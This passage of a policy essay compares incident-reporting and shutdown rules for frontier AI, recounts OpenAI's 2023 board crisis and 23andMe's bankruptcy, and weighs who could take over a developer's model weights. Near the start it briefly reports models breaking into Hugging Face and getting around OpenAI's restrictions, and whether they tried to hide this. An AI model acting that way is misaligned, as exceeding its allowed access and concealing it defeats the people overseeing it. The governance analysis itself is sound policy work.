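If someone stole a frontier developer's model weights, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft under the first heading until someone was hurt, whereas the European Code would require a report within five days.

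Only the fourth kind could apply to the Hugging Face break-in, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that it does. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't clear that the models had tried to hide this. The condition about tests is arguably met, because the test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest part would be proving a materially higher risk of catastrophe from an incident that injured nobody. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

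Arnold and Llerena want developers to report thefts and losses of control even when nobody has been harmed, and to tell governments more about unreleased models. They also suggest that a developer could send a simple notice during an emergency and a full report later. This is a good compromise, since the people who understand the incident best are also the ones trying to stop it.

The deadlines differ even where the definitions match. Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 that it has lost control of a model and that someone has died as a result.

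| Rule | Time allowed | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if more people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | Tuesday 5 January |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Thursday 7 January |
| European Code of Practice | 10 days | Thursday 14 January |
| SB 53, otherwise | 15 days | Tuesday 19 January |

A plan could use the shortest deadline for every report. It would also need a separate step for warning organisations that a model has harmed, because these reports go to government offices and not to them.

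SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework, but neither requires a plan for halting or withdrawing a model. Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. A company could include a shutdown procedure, but it could also comply with a few general paragraphs.

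SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a voluntary promise to halt is legally binding for as long as it stays in the framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company can drop the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Companies may promise less if their promises are enforceable. Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision. But any company's lawyers would now have reason to object to a firm commitment.

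### China's four phases

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China is also extending its general system for handling emergencies to advanced AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (November 2025) lists the system's four phases as prevention, warning, response and recovery.

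Dividing an emergency into phases doesn't ensure that people move from one phase to the next in time. OpenAI had warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face, but no rule that required a response to them.

When the paper appeared, the Chinese authorities were still developing concrete methods for prevention and warning. The paper proposes using safety frameworks like those of Western developers, which would suit these first two phases well. The frameworks would help less with the response phase, since some include no conditions for halting development. Government bodies direct emergency responses in China, so officials could authorize halting a model, but they would still need to know where it was running and how to stop it.

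The table sets out which of the seven questions each set of rules answers.

| Question | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act | China's four phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | The Commission judges a measure necessary; signatories also list conditions in advance | Left to the developer, which sets its own thresholds | A warning, with thresholds still to be settled |
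| Who decides? | The Commission for the EU market; otherwise the developer | Left to the developer | Government bodies |
| What stops? | Availability in the EU; internal use is left to the developer | Left to the developer | Not specified |
| Who depends on it? | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Not specified |
| What happens to the weights? | Signatories guard them until they publish or delete them | The developer describes how it protects unreleased weights | Not specified |
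| How does service resume? | No set test for lifting a restriction | Left to the developer | Through a recovery phase, with no set conditions |
| Who checks? | The AI Office, which can demand access to weights and internal systems | State offices receive reports, but neither law requires inspections | Not specified |

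## Handing over control: OpenAI's board crisis and the 23andMe bankruptcy

When a regulator orders a developer to withdraw a model, somebody still has to guard the weights, pay for the computers and decide what happens next. The developer's managers normally do this, but a shutdown plan also has to cover emergencies in which the managers are the problem or have run out of money. Neither OpenAI nor the genetic testing company 23andMe had a successor ready for such an emergency. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days. 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 and sold the DNA data of about 13 million customers.

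### OpenAI's five days

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and a majority of the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote. OpenAI chose this structure because the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission. It had warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors used this power against the other two, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman.

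| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman, saying he was not "consistently candid" with it, and removes Brockman as chairman. Mira Murati becomes interim chief executive. Microsoft learns of this just before the public does |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors and senior staff press for Altman's return |
| Sunday 19 November | Talks fail, and the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Late that night Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman jobs |
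| Monday 20 November | More than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to follow them to Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, signs the letter |
| Tuesday 21 November | OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board, which keeps only one of the four |

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and neither the staff nor the investors could dismiss the directors. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct hadn't obliged them to dismiss him. The directors gave way because the company couldn't function without people who disagreed with them.

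The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty. OpenAI was arranging a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion and would have let many of them sell their shares. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, supplied the computers and had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Once Microsoft offered jobs to everyone, the threat to leave became credible, because staff could do much the same work at a company the board didn't control. If they had left, the directors would have kept the weights but had hardly anyone to run or guard them.

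OpenAI's directors had also prepared badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or advance notice to key stakeholders. Murati soon sided with those who wanted Altman back. The board reportedly asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic would merge with OpenAI, and he declined. Directors who expect to remove a chief executive could find a successor who has agreed to serve, write an explanation for staff, and sign a contract requiring the cloud partner to keep the computers running for whoever the board appoints.

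The episode doesn't prove that staff will always defeat a board. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not safety concerns. Employees who saw evidence that a model was dangerous might well support the directors. But they would need to see it within hours, and in 2023 the board gave staff very little evidence for its decision.

### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

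OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this clause as one way the company's structure gave it the right incentives. However, OpenAI alone would judge whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to AGI. Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years and itself a 65% chance. The rival meets the suggested trigger, but OpenAI expects to get there first, so it keeps competing. If the rival has made the same promise and reverses the two estimates, neither company stops. OpenAI also didn't specify what assistance would involve, which could range from lending a few engineers to handing over its weights.

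In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, as Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026).

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, after the restructuring, with the clause intact. But in April the company had published new principles that don't mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* found that they put much more emphasis on economic benefits. A competitor would be unwise to rely on the promise to step aside, especially since the Charter gives outsiders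 no way to enforce it.

### How 23andMe's data changed hands

23andMe listed $277.4 million in assets and $214.7 million in liabilities when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Randles (2025), in *DNA Data of 15 Million People Up for Sale After 23andMe Demise*. Much of its financial pressure came from legal claims over a 2023 breach, in which hackers obtained the personal data of about 7 million customers. Such data was also the company's biggest asset, and Credit Slips' *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025) warned that bankruptcy law doesn't protect it particularly well.

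23andMe filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Anne Wojcicki, its co-founder and former chief executive, wanted to buy it, so a committee of independent directors ran the sale.

Seven bidders took part in a May auction that opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with $256 million, ahead of a $146 million bid from TTAM, a nonprofit that Wojcicki had set up to make the bid. TTAM then raised its offer to $305 million. The judge allowed one more round, and Regeneron didn't bid again.

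More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mainly on privacy grounds. Some had laws requiring genetic testing companies to get each customer's express consent before transferring their data. Most settled or stopped opposing the sale, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to object. Neil Richards, a law professor who served as the case's consumer privacy ombudsman, recommended asking every customer for consent. If that wasn't done, he suggested letting the buyer hold the data but not use it until customers agreed.

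In the *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, Judge Brian Walsh rejected 23andMe's argument that bankruptcy law overrode the state consent laws. A bankrupt company must still follow the rules on selling firearms or human organs, and he saw no reason to treat personal data differently. But he approved the sale without requiring consent because the lawyers had structured it so that 23andMe would move the data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that the consent laws didn't apply to a transfer within the same corporate family to keep the business going, or to the sale of the subsidiary's shares.

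Walsh also considered what would happen if he required consent. The parties could get the same result through a reorganisation plan, but that would cost an estimated $20 million more and wouldn't include TTAM's extra privacy promises. TTAM had promised to always let customers delete their data, never share personal information with insurers, and accept limits on reselling the business. It also agreed to set up an independent privacy board.

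About 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, had deleted their accounts since the filing. Walsh acknowledged that no court could guarantee the safety of the remaining customers' data once the sale had closed.

California failed to stop the sale, which went through after an appeals court refused to delay it (White and Williams, *23andMe Sale Update*). The state dropped its appeal in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale*, 2025). In July 2026, Walsh also ruled that California couldn't seek damages over the 2023 data breach from the bankrupt company, by then renamed Chrome Holding, but could seek other remedies (Insurance Journal, *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach*, 2026).

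23andMe's customers could have fared worse, since their data went to a nonprofit that planned to keep the same staff, security practices and privacy policy. But this was partly luck, because a founder wanted the company back and had the money to buy it.

### Model weights in a US bankruptcy

Virtually no bankruptcies have involved serious AI assets, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026). The best-known case, Builder.ai's in 2025, was mostly about alleged fraud. The general rules below are established law, but how they would apply to a frontier developer's weights is inference.

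When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops creditors from seizing its property or suing to collect what it owes. A lender therefore shouldn't be able to take a server that holds model weights. The stay generally doesn't prevent a government from enforcing safety laws, so a shutdown order would probably still bind the company.

But the automatic stay provides no money for guarding the weights. 23andMe asked to borrow up to $35 million to get through its bankruptcy. At $2 per chip-hour, that amount would run 100,000 chips for about a week.

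In a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an AI developer's managers would normally stay in charge and could keep serving customers. In Chapter 7, which is for liquidation, a trustee takes over and the business usually closes. The trustee would probably be a lawyer or an accountant and might have to find every copy of the model weights after the engineers had left.

Developers protect weights mainly as trade secrets, if at all, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*. The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, but failing companies tend to cut their security budgets. Creditors would have a financial reason to pay for security, because weak security could destroy the value of the weights they hope to sell.

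A partner that has licensed the weights could probably keep using them if the developer went bankrupt. Bankruptcy law lets a licensee of intellectual property keep its rights even if the bankrupt owner rejects the contract, and Baker Donelson expects this to cover weights that qualify as trade secrets. These rights generally survive a sale, so a buyer might not get the only legitimate copy.

The firm also suggests escrow agreements, under which customers receive the weights if the developer becomes insolvent. This makes sense for a hospital that relies on a small specialist model, but with a frontier model it would create new copies when the developer was least able to track them.

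A bankruptcy court can approve a sale of a developer's assets free of most existing claims, and the proceeds then go to creditors. A lender whose loan is secured by the model weights can usually bid the amount it is owed instead of cash, so a bank or investment fund could end up owning a frontier model.

Creditors might also prefer several buyers to one. Suppose a single company would pay $10 billion for exclusive rights, while five companies would each pay $3 billion for a copy. Selling five copies would raise $5 billion more, but five companies would then have to guard the weights instead of one. Losing bidders could also be a risk if they received the weights to inspect, so the seller should have bidders test the model through an API instead.

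**Who may buy.** Walsh's reasoning suggests that export controls would apply to a bankrupt developer as they would to any other. 23andMe conceded that federal restrictions still bound it. The Commerce Department could presumably require a licence by letter, as it did with Claude Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats that order as a sign of how much control the US government can have over any AI developer. The department would be on stronger legal ground with a sale to a foreign buyer than it was with Claude Fable 5, because the sale would send the weights themselves abroad.

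The government can also block foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds, but neither power would ensure that an American buyer could protect the weights from theft. Bankruptcy law provides for a privacy ombudsman but has no equivalent for security, so a judge might hear about the problem only if officials objected. The structure of the 23andMe sale also suggests that a rule against transferring weights might not stop someone from buying the subsidiary that holds them, unless the rule also covers changes of ownership.

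Old models may still be dangerous even if nobody will buy them. A bankruptcy trustee can normally abandon property that is worthless to creditors, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that a trustee couldn't abandon toxic waste in violation of state laws protecting public health. Nobody knows whether a court would treat model weights the same way. A developer could avoid the question by setting aside money in advance to guard or destroy them.

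| Question | OpenAI, 2023 | 23andMe, 2025 | A bankrupt frontier developer (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | The directors' loss of trust in Altman | Legal claims, losses and a failed search for a buyer | The company can't pay for computers or staff |
| Who decides? | The board, until staff and Microsoft forced it to give way | Independent directors, with a judge's approval | Managers or a trustee, with a judge's approval |
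| What stops? | Nothing | Nothing | Probably training first, since customers pay for inference |
| Who depends on it? | Customers, and Microsoft's own products | Customers and medical researchers | Customers, who may have only weeks to find a fallback |
| What happens to the asset? | The weights stay where they are | The data moves to a subsidiary, which TTAM buys | One or more buyers get the weights, and licensees keep their rights |
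| How does service resume? | It never stops | It never stops | Under the buyer, if it has enough computers |
| Who checks? | WilmerHale, afterwards | The ombudsman, the states and the judge | A judge, but nobody has the specific job of checking the buyer's security |

### Who could take over

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people mostly give control away to AI, one delegation at a time, rather than losing it. It calls for every developer to publish who can stop a model, who can override that person, and who outside the company checks the decision. The answer must include a name, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has. OpenAI's board had the legal power to change the company's leadership, but hadn't tested whether the change would hold.

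The paper doesn't discuss bankruptcy or how to choose a successor, but its standards are useful for comparing the candidates.

A named officer could take over fastest. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare handing control to an AI agent with granting a power of attorney, which has to be in writing, name a person, set limits and be revocable. A company could give an officer control of its weights on the same terms. But one person can be unreachable, open to bribery or wrong, and may hesitate to act against an employer. The paper warns that people who fear personal blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep the death rate down.

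Giving one person full control of a frontier model would also concentrate a great deal of power. In an emergency, the officer needs authority only to stop the model and guard the weights. Restarting or selling the model should require other people's consent.

A trust could hold the weights for a purpose other than profit. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan by the think tank New Consensus for dealing with failed banks and AI companies, proposes putting the companies' data in trusts whose trustees owe their duty to the public. Trustees could similarly hold the keys to the weights. However, they would have no engineers or computers of their own, and OpenAI's directors lasted five days without the support of people who had them. The trustees would also be a small, unelected group, and much would depend on who appointed them. A change of legal form can leave the same person in charge, as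 with TTAM, a nonprofit that Wojcicki funds and runs.

Another developer would have the engineers, computers and secure buildings. OpenAI envisaged this kind of successor in its Charter, and its board reportedly approached one in 2023. The main objection is that a transfer to a rival would leave fewer companies in control of the technology. New Consensus argues that selling a failed developer to a surviving giant replaces one kind of fragility with another, because the buyer becomes even more important to the economy. The buyer could also use the extra model to speed up its own research. Having the rival store an encrypted copy while somebody else holds the key would reduce these risks.

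A state-appointed administrator would have the clearest legal authority. New Consensus wants a federal receiver, modelled on the FDIC, that could take over a failing developer and turn it into a public research institute. Levies on the industry would pay for it. The receiver could freeze the weights and override any company policy to delete them, which would protect evidence but might block a sensible decision to destroy a dangerous model. The institute would give academic and nonprofit researchers access to the weights under safety rules, which would increase the number of people who need to be monitored.

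The government, which already controls the police and the armed forces, would also control a frontier model. Laws might restrain it, but jhallard (2026), a former technical employee of a frontier developer, expects a sufficiently determined government to change them (*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*). Public ownership could also weaken regulation. In *The Shareholder's Brake*, scenarica argues that a government with shares in a developer loses money whenever it restrains the company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says that China may see ties between American developers and their government as part of an effort to contain it.

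An administrator also can't force researchers to stay, and might be too cautious to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse but never used the strongest ones.

Their own proposal separates the power to stop a model from the power to use it. An independent team inside each developer could block large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents working outside a secure test environment. A fund financed by all the developers would employ the team, and the person with the power to stop a model wouldn't report to the chief executive. An emergency stop would be short, only an independent body could extend it, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal.

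This is a good safeguard against concentrated power, because the supervisors would gain nothing they could use or sell. It is weaker against a company that wants to escape, because it would begin as a contract. The authors concede that a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad, which is why they eventually want a law. They disclose that three of the four of them work on tools for this kind of decision review.

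The candidates could share the job. The officer could stop the model, while restarting or selling it would need three of five key-holders, drawn from the company, a trust and a public authority. If each key-holder is reachable on a given night with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least three is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

That is good enough for a restart or a sale, which can wait until morning.
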